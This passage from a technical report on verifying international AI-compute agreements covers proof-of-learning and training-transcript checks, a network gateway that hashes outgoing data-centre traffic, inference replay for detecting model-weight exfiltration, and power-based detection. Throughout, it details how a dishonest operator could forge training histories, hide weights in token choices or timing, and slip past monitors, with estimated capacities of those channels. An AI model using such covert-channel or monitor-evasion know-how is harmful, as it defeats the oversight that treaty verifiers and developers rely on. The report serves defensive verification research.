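Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, and they expected a forger's shortcuts to produce large ones. The amount of computation the verifier needs depends on how much of the training it repeats. In their experiments, one pass through the data took 390 steps. If the prover saved a checkpoint every 39 steps and the verifier repeated one segment per pass, the verifier would do a tenth of the original work.

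The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order it combines the parts in can vary. Each difference is tiny, but it carries over into every later training step.

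Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image-recognition network. They expressed the error as a percentage of the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. When they repeated single steps from saved weights, the error was about 0.1 per cent. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, it was about 96 per cent, so the copy was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model. The verifier therefore has to check short segments, with a tolerance above the largest error an honest prover would produce but well below the distance between separately trained models.

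To check a snapshot, the verifier would also repeat the training from the last checkpoint before the snapshot up to the step at which the chip recorded it. Rounding differences would keep the hashes from matching at that step, so the verifier would compare the numbers in the prover's shard with its own.

By 2023, as Shavit noted, later papers had shown that false histories could pass the original test.

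### A prover that knows the true history

Proof-of-learning protects against a thief who has the final weights and the data but not the history. The thief gains only if forging a history costs less than training the model honestly. A prover that has broken a treaty carried out the run, so it already has the true transcript and can alter it. It may also be willing to spend more than the run cost. Shavit suggests that a state might pay double to train a forbidden model without detection.

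He therefore defines a stricter standard, "proof of training transcript", which combines a rule for how the prover trains and reports with a test for the verifier to apply. It has four parts:

| Requirement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Honest histories pass. | The test accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. |
| False histories fail. | No forging method within a set budget passes with probability above 1 − δ₂. |
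| Checking is cheap. | The test takes at most J units of computing time. |
| Forging is expensive. | The guarantee against false histories covers every forging method that takes less than F. |

Suppose a run took 10²⁵ FLOP, and a method achieved a J of 10²³ and an F of 10²⁷. The verifier could then check the run using 1 per cent of the run's compute, and the guarantee would hold against any prover that used less than 100 times the run's compute on a forgery. δ₂ is the lowest chance of detection that such a prover would face. In the earlier example with a gain of 60 and a penalty of 100, a δ₂ of 0.4 would be enough for deterrence if detection also removed the gain.

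A transcript counts as false under this definition only if its data or settings differ from the true ones by more than a set amount, so the guarantee does not cover small lies. These may matter little if the rule limits total computing, but a small part of the record could determine whether a developer broke a rule against particular training data.

The verifier also sees only one shard of the network, so a prover might try to keep that shard and invent the rest. Shavit expects this to be about as hard as forging a history for a whole network, because the invented layers would need believable histories and would need to exchange the right signals with the real shard throughout training. He offers this as an intuition and leaves it to others to find a provably secure method.

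Baker and colleagues suggest a way to weaken the prover. If the verifier has accounted for all large-scale computing, and none of the declared work consisted of forging transcripts, the prover has little computing power left to forge one. This would bring the problem closer to the one Jia and colleagues studied. But the argument is partly circular, since the accounts are reliable only if the prover's declarations are true, and the verifier needs the transcripts to establish that.

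### Testing which data the model saw

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a "proof of training data", in which the prover has to convince the verifier that a particular dataset produced the final weights. The prover's training transcript has to be both faithful and unique. It is faithful if training on the declared data would produce the declared checkpoints, and unique if the prover could not find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training.

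The scheme secures uniqueness by removing the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The prover hashes every training example, joins the hashes with a random number of its own, and hashes the result. This final hash seeds a public random number generator, which produces both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the prover later changed one bit of one example, the seed would change, and the new order would no longer fit the checkpoints. The prover also could not design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must fix the examples before it knows what the weights will be when each one is used.

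To check faithfulness, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a network briefly memorises the examples it has just trained on. The network's "loss" on an example measures how badly it predicts that example. They define memorisation as the average loss on examples kept out of training, minus the loss on the example being tested. A high value means the network predicts the tested example better than unfamiliar ones.

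The researchers trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) over 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every thousand steps. On average, memorisation of each block of data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. Published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, showed the same pattern in models with up to a billion weights, and the pattern was clearer in the larger ones. Testing 1 per cent of the examples in every segment would take about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training, not counting any re-execution.

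Choi and colleagues then tried the tests on several kinds of false history:

| False history | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | Memory of the earlier data stopped abruptly at the join. | The weights jumped at the join. |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The usual pattern was missing. | The loss on held-out data could look normal. |
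| Between 5 and 95 per cent of the declared data left out of training | The test distinguished even small omissions from honest training. | Re-execution could confirm the omission. |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | The test found no difference. | The weights moved further than usual, and re-execution did not reproduce the checkpoint. |

Undeclared data is hard to detect because the verifier cannot test whether the network has memorised examples that the verifier has never seen. Re-executing a segment exposed undeclared data even when it amounted to only 5 per cent of the segment, but the verifier has to pick a segment that contains some. If a tenth of the segments contain undeclared data, re-executing 22 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in a thousand does, re-executing a hundred gives a 10 per cent chance.

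The size of the weight changes can guide the choice, but Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments and some small changes to the weights, and that false settings might hide other violations. Memorisation also appears to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. These gaps are more serious for a ban on certain data than for a limit on computing, because a small addition uses few operations but a few examples may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

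### Re-execution under constraints

Baker and colleagues extend this approach to other kinds of computing. The verifier reruns random parts of the declared work to test faithfulness, and checks that the record meets further constraints that would be hard to satisfy with a false record. Baker and colleagues list fourteen possible constraints, including the random start, the random order and the memorisation pattern. The verifier could also ask for intermediate results, such as the individual weight updates, and check that they can be reproduced. It could compare the record with values that the chips logged independently. Or it could check whether the model improved at the rate predicted by scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing. These formulas are imprecise and may hold only for certain kinds of model.

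Re-executing a segment shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but not that the program really trains a model. A program could load prepared weights from its supposed data, and the verifier would still reproduce the checkpoint perfectly. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier examine the code and data as well. They expect this to be easier than searching software for every hidden function, because the verifier only needs to know whether such a function was active on the declared data.

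They think a new kind of forgery would face many obstacles, but they do not know which constraints would be enough to prevent one. Experiments have tested only a few of these constraints, and one forgery might satisfy several related ones at once.

### Removing the numerical noise

A tolerance leaves room for small alterations. If honest repetitions gave exactly the same numbers, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and treat any difference as an error or a lie.

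In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced training results exactly on different types of chip. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the results as it goes. The small differences between chips are mostly in the extra digits, so rounding removes them. But if a number lies almost exactly between two rounded values, one chip may round it up and another down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions, and an auditor with a different chip copies them in these borderline cases.

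Their method is "optimistic" because a client accepts the model unless it becomes suspicious and asks for an audit. Both parties arrange the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one hash represents them all. If the top hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If they differ, the parties compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first checkpoint that differs. With 18,000 checkpoints, this takes about fifteen comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed part of the training to decide who is wrong.

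Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical results on three types of Nvidia chip when they trained an image-recognition network with 23 million weights and continued training a GPT-2 model with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A dishonest trainer could manipulate the rounding log, but only to choose among the few models that differ in borderline rounding cases. All of these models would still come from the declared data and settings.

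The procedure settles disputes with little computation, but the auditor first has to repeat the entire run. That may be acceptable for a company checking a training job it has paid for. For a treaty, it would require the heavy computation that led Jia and colleagues to sample segments. A verifier could presumably use the rounding log on sampled segments instead, but the log is large. For GPT-2, it took about 18 megabytes for a step of 512 tokens. At that rate, the 8.8 billion tokens in the experiment by Choi and colleagues would need roughly 300 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues left training spread over many chips to future work.

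### Larger tests in 2026

The company Gensyn has since applied exact reproducibility to a complete run on many chips. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s in about a month. Gensyn's software makes every type of chip add numbers in the same order and follow the same rounding rules, rather than logging rounding decisions. It also fixes the order in which the cluster combines results. An auditor can therefore repeat any of the 80,957 steps on a single machine, even one with a different kind of processor, and should get exactly the same bits.

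This removes the tolerance, but on the full cluster the reproducible software was about five times slower than ordinary optimised software. Hashing at every step raised that to nearly seven times, though the team expects to eliminate most of the hashing delay. A fivefold slowdown is an overhead of 400 per cent, and Shavit thought provers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent.

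Exact repetition also cannot verify steps that nobody repeats. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors check different steps until they have covered the whole run. That suits an open model, whose data anyone can download, better than a secret one. If only one step in the run were false, a verifier that repeated a thousand random steps would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding it.

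*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking during training. After every step, the software takes a "sketch" of the weights, a much smaller set of numbers calculated from them, and adds its hash to a chain that also commits to the data for that step. It then re-executes a random 1 per cent of the steps. The sketches are meant to reveal changes made to the weights between steps, and the re-execution reveals steps that did not follow the declared procedure. The verifier can check the finished chain on an ordinary processor.

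Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. In the largest test, on two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If m steps are false and re-executing a false step always reveals it, checking a 1 per cent sample of steps catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ᵐ. That is 1 per cent for one false step, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for about 460. The measured detection rates for undeclared data closely matched the theoretical ones. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter the weights of a 100-million-weight model without affecting the sketch, and found no meaningful change in the model's behaviour that escaped detection.

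Their method depends on a small program that runs on the trainer's computer, chooses the steps to repeat and signs the record. They assume the trainer cannot forge or alter this program, which they protect by making its code very hard to understand. The attacker in their analysis controls the training software, memory and storage as an ordinary user would. A state that owns the building and can take the machines apart is a stronger opponent, so a treaty verifier would probably want the program to run on hardware that both sides had examined.

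### What each countermeasure excludes

The prover can commit to its data and settings before training starts. In Shavit's version, the chip's firmware logs a hash of them, which proves that the commitment came before the snapshot of the weights. When it commits, the prover does not know what weights the chip will record, so it cannot make up a training record to fit them. The table compares this with other countermeasures.

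| Countermeasure | What it excludes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to data and settings in advance | A history written to fit a snapshot after the event | Training on further data that the commitment does not mention |
| Starting weights from a public generator and a short seed | A long run presented as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended | False steps after an honest start |
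| Order of the data derived from its own hash | Examples that the prover designed or rearranged to steer the weights | Undeclared examples inserted among the declared ones |
| Undisclosed tests | A history adjusted to pass only the published tests | A history that also happens to pass the secret ones |
| Exact reproducibility | Alterations small enough to fit within a tolerance | Alterations in segments that nobody repeats, and programs that only appear to train |

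The first three countermeasures work best together. If the prover only had to commit to its data, it could still choose convenient starting weights, and if it only had to start from random weights, it could choose the data afterwards. Even together, the countermeasures do not prove that the prover used only the declared data, so the verifier still has to re-execute some segments.

The requirement for a random start also causes trouble for honest provers, because developers often continue training an existing model. Jia and colleagues would accept this if every earlier model had its own proof, back to one with a random start. But an honest prover must then pass at every stage, so its overall chance of passing falls with each one. If each of three linked proofs has a 95 per cent chance of acceptance, the whole chain has only an 86 per cent chance. A verifier would have to make each test more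 lenient or investigate more false alarms. Exact reproducibility would help, since an honestly recorded segment would always pass.

Undisclosed tests are harder to evaluate because nobody outside the verifier's organisation can measure their detection rate. A test may also lose much of its value once the verifier reveals it by making an accusation.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The model produces its training data during the run, so the prover cannot commit to the data beforehand or use the data's hash to derive a random order for the whole run. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method for this reason, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitment to it. This gap could matter because one of Shavit's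 examples of a possible rule concerns models that learn to write code through reinforcement learning.

Choi and colleagues cover a simpler case, in which a developer receives its data in instalments and trains on each one before seeing the next. The prover derives a new seed from every instalment. This works if each instalment is too large for the prover to search through the possible orders for a convenient one. A developer could in principle treat large batches of attempts the same way. But the prover would know the current weights while producing each batch, and could select attempts that moved the weights in a direction it wanted. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could check for this by examining how the prover generated the data, but they offer no tested method.

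Some of their other constraints do not require the data in advance. The prover could send the verifier hashes at short intervals during the run, or include a random number from the verifier in its calculations. Either would help show when the prover produced each result and make the history harder to rewrite later. With Liu and Sharma's step-by-step records, the prover also commits to each batch only when training uses it, although their experiments covered ordinary training on fixed text.

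A full check would have to repeat the attempts, the scoring and the weight updates. Repeating the attempts means rerunning inference, which works as a check only if the model gives the same answers again or the verifier knows how much they should vary. Scoring could be harder to repeat if it depended on a human judge or a website that had since changed. In those cases the verifier could confirm that the recorded scores led to the recorded weights, but it would need other evidence for the scores themselves.

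### Evidence at frontier scale

Nobody has proved any of these methods secure against a state for a frontier training run. Jia and colleagues analysed particular kinds of forgery, and others later got past their test. Choi and colleagues describe their own tests as heuristics. In arguing for a random order, they also treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. Liu and Sharma prove a limit on the chance that a false record passes, but only under their assumptions about the program that signs the record. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would need fewer assumptions, but Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say this would take a prohibitive amount of computing for large language models, and they prove only how well the finished model performs.

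The experiments are also far smaller than the runs a treaty would cover. The OPEN-1B run took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is less than half the 10²² FLOP at which the draft agreement would begin to require approval, and less than 1/200,000 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Larger runs use many more chips, so the order of calculations can vary in more places and there are more hardware faults to explain.

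Re-executing even 1 per cent of a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about 29 days, nearly all of the 30 days that Shavit allows for detection after a run ends. The verifier could start earlier, use more chips or repeat less of the run. It would also need hardware similar enough to the prover's to reproduce the results, and Choi and colleagues warn that this may be impractical if the prover uses specialised or very expensive machines. They suggest that the prover could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints closer together, so that the verifier would only have to repeat a short stretch. The prover would then know which segment was being checked, but it could not change the checkpoints at either end because it had already committed to them.

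The verifier does not yet have a measured value of δ₂ to use in the deterrence calculation. The published detection rates apply to particular kinds of false history, mostly in small models, and a prover with the true transcript and a large budget would look for a kind that nobody has tested. A useful trial would give a team acting as the prover the true transcript of a completed run of realistic size, let it spend more than the run cost, and count how many of its false transcripts passed.

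## Checking what enters and leaves the data centre

Weight snapshots and training transcripts rely on hashes from the prover's own chips. If the verifier does not trust those chips, it can monitor the cables around them instead. Cankaya and colleagues propose isolating a whole cluster, fitting network taps to every cable that connects it to the outside, and giving the verifier hashes of all the data that passes through. The verifier later challenges a random sample of the hashes, and the prover has to show that a declared computation accounts for the corresponding data.

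The prover can still do undeclared work inside the cluster, but the taps can make it pointless by keeping the results from getting out. The prover defeats the scheme if it gets useful results out without the verifier recognising them. To profit from a secretly trained model, for example, the prover would have to get the weights or the model's answers past the taps. Cankaya and colleagues designed the scheme for data centres that do inference for customers, where most outgoing traffic is text generated by an AI model.

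### The path of a packet

Networks send data in small packets. Each packet has a payload, which holds the content, and a header with the address and other delivery details. When a model answers a customer, the answer leaves the data centre like this:

1. The AI chips produce the next token of the answer. Their server puts it in a packet and sends it across the internal network to the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of the header that the sender could have chosen freely, so that they cannot carry a message. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right machine.
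3. The gateway holds the packet for a few milliseconds and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets can also carry information.
4. A processor in the gateway hashes the payload together with those of neighbouring packets, and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.
5. The packet goes on to the equipment that encrypts traffic for the internet, and from there to the customer.
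6. The prover stores the payload and notes which answers each hash covers.

A customer's request takes the same path in reverse. If the prover also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted payloads, and the prover keeps the keys so that the evaluation facility can decrypt the sampled records later.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet holds one token, and the model writes two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover has to bring both prompts and both answers to the evaluation facility, where a computer rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them again. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computing to repeat for each challenge, up to a month's worth if there were only one hash a month.

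Hashing too little data at a time would expose the prover's secrets. If a hash covered a single token and the rest of the packet was predictable, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in a month, one specialised chip could recover meaningful text up to about seven tokens long by this method. They recommend sending at least ten tokens per packet, or hashing about a hundred packets together.

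The prover also has to store a lot of data. For a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues put the outgoing traffic at 1.26 million terabytes a year. Hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The traffic estimate is deliberately high, because it assumes about 200 bytes of packaging per token and no compression.

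### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

Each party may suspect the processors in the gateway that it did not make. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The gateway avoids this problem by letting each party check the output of the other's processors.

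It does this with optical splitters. The simplest kind fuses the glass cores of two fibres, so light entering one leaves through both. A splitter has no electronics or software, and inspectors from either side can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier owns the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on the processor's outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of the signal, which the prover compares with hashes computed from its own records. This comparison would reveal extra data, but not a message hidden in the timing or brightness of the light. The signal therefore passes through a device owned by the prover, which reads the bits and resends them on its own schedule. That device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the verifier's processor for comparison.

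The gateway also needs random numbers to put in the packet headers. If one party chose them, it could use them to send a message. A fixed public rule would prevent that, but it would make some of the numbers predictable, which outsiders could exploit to hijack connections. The prover and verifier therefore generate the numbers jointly. Each party's device picks a number and commits to it with a hash, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway compares them bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101.

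The result is random as long as at least one party chose its number at random. Neither party can steer the result, because each had to commit to a number before seeing the other's. The devices prepare long lists of these results in advance and use them in a fixed order, so packets do not have to wait. Both parties can use their splitters to check that the gateway put the right number in each header.

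### How many records to challenge

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges give the verifier a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one, because the chance that every challenge misses is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 0.04.

The prover can reduce this chance by falsifying a smaller share of the records, but the false records will then carry less data in total. The table gives the number of challenges needed for a 96 per cent chance of detection. The computing times use an example from *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, in which each record has 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion weights for each token. They assume an H100 works at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The last column is for the cluster of 100,000 chips, and assumes that every token in a false record could be any word in the vocabulary, so each token carries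 about 17 bits.

| Share of false records | Challenges needed | Time to re-execute them on one H100 | Most data the false records could carry in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,200 | 2.7 hours | 37 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32,000 | 27 hours | 3.7 gigabytes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.2 million | 111 days | 37 megabytes |

Even the number of challenges in the last row is feasible, since 111 chips could do the work in a day. But the verifier may need fewer challenges if it keeps sampling. Suppose it makes 3,200 challenges every day. A prover that sends data out more slowly has fewer false records each day but needs more days, and the two effects cancel. By the time false records have carried 37 gigabytes, the chance of detection is 96 per cent at any speed. Sending out the weights of a one-terabyte model would take 27 times as much data, so detection would be practically certain. But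 for one gigabyte, the chance is only about 8 per cent.

### Replaying an answer

To recognise a false answer, the verifier has to know what the model should have written. This is difficult because a language model's output is partly random. At each step, the network gives every token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If computers did not round numbers, anyone with the prompt, weights, settings and seed could reproduce the answer exactly.

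Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* to catch a thief who has taken control of a company's inference server and hides the model's weights in the server's answers. A treaty verifier has much the same problem, except that the suspect owns the data centre.

In this method, a separate server takes a random sample of recorded prompts, answers and seeds. It runs each recorded prompt and answer through the network together instead of generating a new answer, because a single different token would change the text that follows. This produces the scores at every position in one pass, usually at least three times as fast as a model writes. The server then adds the random numbers from the seed to the scores and estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to pick each recorded token.

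Suppose the totals are 8.31 for "river", 8.30 for "stream" and 5.20 for "bank". A small rounding difference could reverse the order of the first two, so the verifier has to accept either. Rounding would not put "bank" first, so the verifier would flag it.

A dishonest sender can still choose between "river" and "stream", which can carry one bit of information. Rinberg and colleagues prove that such choices limit how much information a sender can send without being flagged. They measured this limit for four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. One of the models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a free choice of token would carry about 17 bits. The check reduced this by more than 99.5 per cent, to less than 0.1 bit per token.

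The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 1 per cent, but the main text gives 0.01 per cent. A single flagged token is weak evidence of cheating, because if false alarms occur independently, a rate of 0.01 per cent per token would flag at least one token in about 6 per cent of honest 600-token answers, and a rate of 1 per cent would do so in nearly all of them.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used a similar check in *DiFR* to test whether a provider is running the model it advertises. They tested three models in nine configurations, with about a million tokens for each. When the provider was honest, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When the provider stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, the check detected this almost perfectly from 300 tokens. A smaller change, lower precision in the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

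A second method compares compressed copies of the network's internal calculations, and detected the 4-bit weights from only two tokens. But it cannot show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could run the correct model on text from any source and record the calculations.

Differences between chips make small deviations harder to detect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the check could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting when the honest comparison data came from several kinds of hardware. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference by having a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check.

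These tests also involved changes that affected all of a provider's output. A prover that breaks a treaty might falsify only a few answers, and averaging over thousands of tokens could hide them.

### How much could still leave unrecognised

Cankaya and colleagues use the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B to estimate how much data a large data centre could send out without failing the replay check. They assume that 200,000 chips are all doing inference at full capacity, that each produces 2,000 tokens a second, and that the prover controls every answer. At 0.1 bit per token, this comes to 40 million bits a second. The table compares this rate with their estimate for reported failures and with a data centre that has no replay check.

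| Route | Assumptions | Information that could leave | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output without replay | 17 bits per token | 6.9 gigabits a second | About 20 minutes |
| Model output with replay | 0.1 bit per token | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
| Reported failures | 96 failures a day, each carrying at most 13 bits | About 1 kilobit a day | More than 20 million years |

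Cankaya and colleagues took the failure rate from the training of Meta's Llama 3 because they found no figures for inference. They give no final estimate of how much information the timing of packets can carry, but they expect that once the gateway fixes the number and order of packets on each connection, timing will carry far less than the model's output.

Rinberg and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion from the same measurement. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The difference comes almost entirely from the amount of outgoing text, which they assume is one terabyte a day. The data centre in the table could send about 74 terabytes a day if every token were a free choice.

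Capping the traffic would help, and Anthropic has already adopted upload limits to protect its weights, according to a post on the forum LessWrong by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. But they add that a company cannot easily restrict the text its models produce, because customers pay for that text.

The figure of 0.1 bit per token could be too high or too low. It treats every acceptable token as a free choice, which probably overstates what a sender could use. But it comes from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary might find prompts that leave more choices open. The 40 megabits a second is therefore a worst case for the amount of traffic, but not necessarily for the prompts.

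They also prove a tighter limit of about 0.02 bits per token under extra conditions. One condition is that the receiver does not know the seed, so a treaty verifier could rely on this limit only if it kept the seeds secret from anyone outside who might be helping the prover.

Records that stay within the tolerance always pass, so the verifier can reduce the leak only by making the tolerance smaller.

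### Exact replay

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, from June 2026, argues that for most inference the tolerance could be zero. It finds that the rounding differences are determined by the type of chip, the software versions, the exact weights, how the prover divides the model among its chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. When these conditions were the same, unmodified inference software gave identical results on every run, even on different chips of the same type.

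The exceptions involved "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In the experiments, these occurred only in certain code for models with weights compressed to integers.

The verifier may not have the same chips as the prover, so the paper also presents a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. The main tests used parts of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. In one test of 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million intermediate numbers from an A100. It also reproduced a full pass through the model's 36 layers for short texts. It failed in one case on the H100, with a 100-token text. Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine, so 38 per cent of the numbers in one step differed.

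With exact replay, the verifier no longer has to accept both "river" and "stream", because only one can be right. The 0.1 bit per token would disappear from any output the method covers. The seeds would still need to come from a source the prover cannot influence, such as the joint draw that supplies the header numbers.

Exact results can also reveal how the prover used its chips. If the prover added an undeclared request to a batch, the rounding of the declared answers might change. But batch size had no effect on the results when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. It also had no visible effect when the verifier repeated the work on another type of chip, because the differences between the two chips' results were just as large.

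The software for V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the same result for any batch size. That makes replay easier because nobody has to record the batch size, but it also means that adding an undeclared request to a batch doesn't change the declared answers. The parties to an agreement might therefore prefer software whose rounding does depend on the batch size.

The method does not yet cover frontier models. Most of them use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network handles each token, and the imitation program does not support this design. Several such models did give identical results when the same hardware repeated the work, and the paper's analysis of the code suggests that the program could be extended to them. The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips. Training uses atomic additions in more places, although developers can replace them.

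Imitating a chip in software is slow, but checking only a sample of the records keeps the amount of computation manageable. By the paper's estimates, checking 3,200 average records a day would take at least 30 server processors, and checking 32,000 very long ones would take at least 2,750.

### Limiting the unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes sending all traffic through a device that records commitments to the encrypted data. When the verifier challenges an output, the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well, though not necessarily exactly. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for other information.

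If the permitted computation gives a token a probability q, the standard measure of the information it leaves unexplained in that token is −log₂ q bits. That is one bit for a probability of one half and about 0.0014 bits for 99.9 per cent. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 980 tokens at 99.9 per cent and 20 at one half would together leave about 21 unexplained bits. An agreement could limit how many unexplained bits may leave the data centre each day. Such a limit would also work for hardware that nobody can reproduce exactly, although the parties would have to agree on the number.

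The proposal gives three ways to repeat the computation without exposing secrets. The prover could do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. Such proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion weights, so proving one 600-token answer would take about 18 days. The proposal includes a plan for a prototype, but no results from one.

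### What the gateway cannot rule out

Some violations produce a result of only a few bits. A prover might secretly compute whether a weapon design would work, which takes one bit to report, or which of a thousand candidates is best, which takes ten. The kilobit a day that failures could carry is more than enough for that. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block every bit is probably futile, so the verifier also needs ways to detect the computation itself, such as measuring power use and spare capacity.

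Besides model output, the traffic also includes engineers' remote logins, files loaded by machines, and temperature and fan speed readings from equipment. A verifier cannot replay a temperature reading, so the parties would need rules on how much information of this kind may leave. Cankaya lists as an open question whether all outgoing traffic can be explained. Training spread over several data centres raises a similar difficulty, because the data that leave one site might go to unmonitored chips. A reader replying to Cankaya on LessWrong suggested requiring every hash recorded at the exit of one monitored site to match a hash recorded at the entrance of another.

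The gateway hashes incoming data but does not limit what they contain, so someone outside could use prompts, images or files to pass instructions or data for undeclared work into the cluster. The gateway could rephrase prompts, but this might make the service worse, and Cankaya and colleagues leave it to future research.

Information can also leave a building without using its network cables, for example by radio, through the power supply or on a drive in someone's pocket. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that taps work only if they intercept all or nearly all communication. Cankaya therefore proposes that guards and cameras monitor everyone who enters, and that sensors check for suspicious radio signals and sounds.

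Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, but their cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Most of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges use similar taps to record trades, other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and a programmable chip costing about $4,000 should compute hashes fast enough for the whole cluster. A first demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway and one server for the checks. Cankaya and colleagues expect the equipment to cost less than the engineers' time, and they want security specialists to try to defeat both the gateway and the wider monitoring scheme.

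## Looking for undeclared work in power, current and spare capacity

Some undeclared work is worth doing even if only a few bits of the result leave the data centre, and checks on the network cables cannot rule out such work. The verifier can also look for the computation itself, because every operation uses electricity and chip time. A meter clamped to a power cable does not rely on the chip's software, and the verifier can own the meter.

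A verifier could use power and current readings to estimate how much computation ran and to check whether it was the declared kind. So far, the evidence is much stronger for the second use.

### How much work a power reading can hide

A power reading alone doesn't give an exact count of operations, because the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Most of the difference comes from the number format, since 32-bit arithmetic switches far more transistors than 8-bit arithmetic. The values being processed also change the energy by nearly a factor of two, because zeros cause less switching.

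Even if the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in a 16-bit format, each operation may have used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. A chip that used 219 joules for computing may therefore have performed from 100 trillion to nearly 200 trillion operations.

Kimpson and colleagues use these ranges to calculate the most undeclared work that a power reading cannot exclude:

1. The energy used over a period has three parts: the declared operations times their average cost, the undeclared operations times theirs, and the overhead that the chip draws anyway.
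2. An honest run could have cost 2.19 picojoules per operation, with the overhead at its highest. The verifier can object only if the total is above that.
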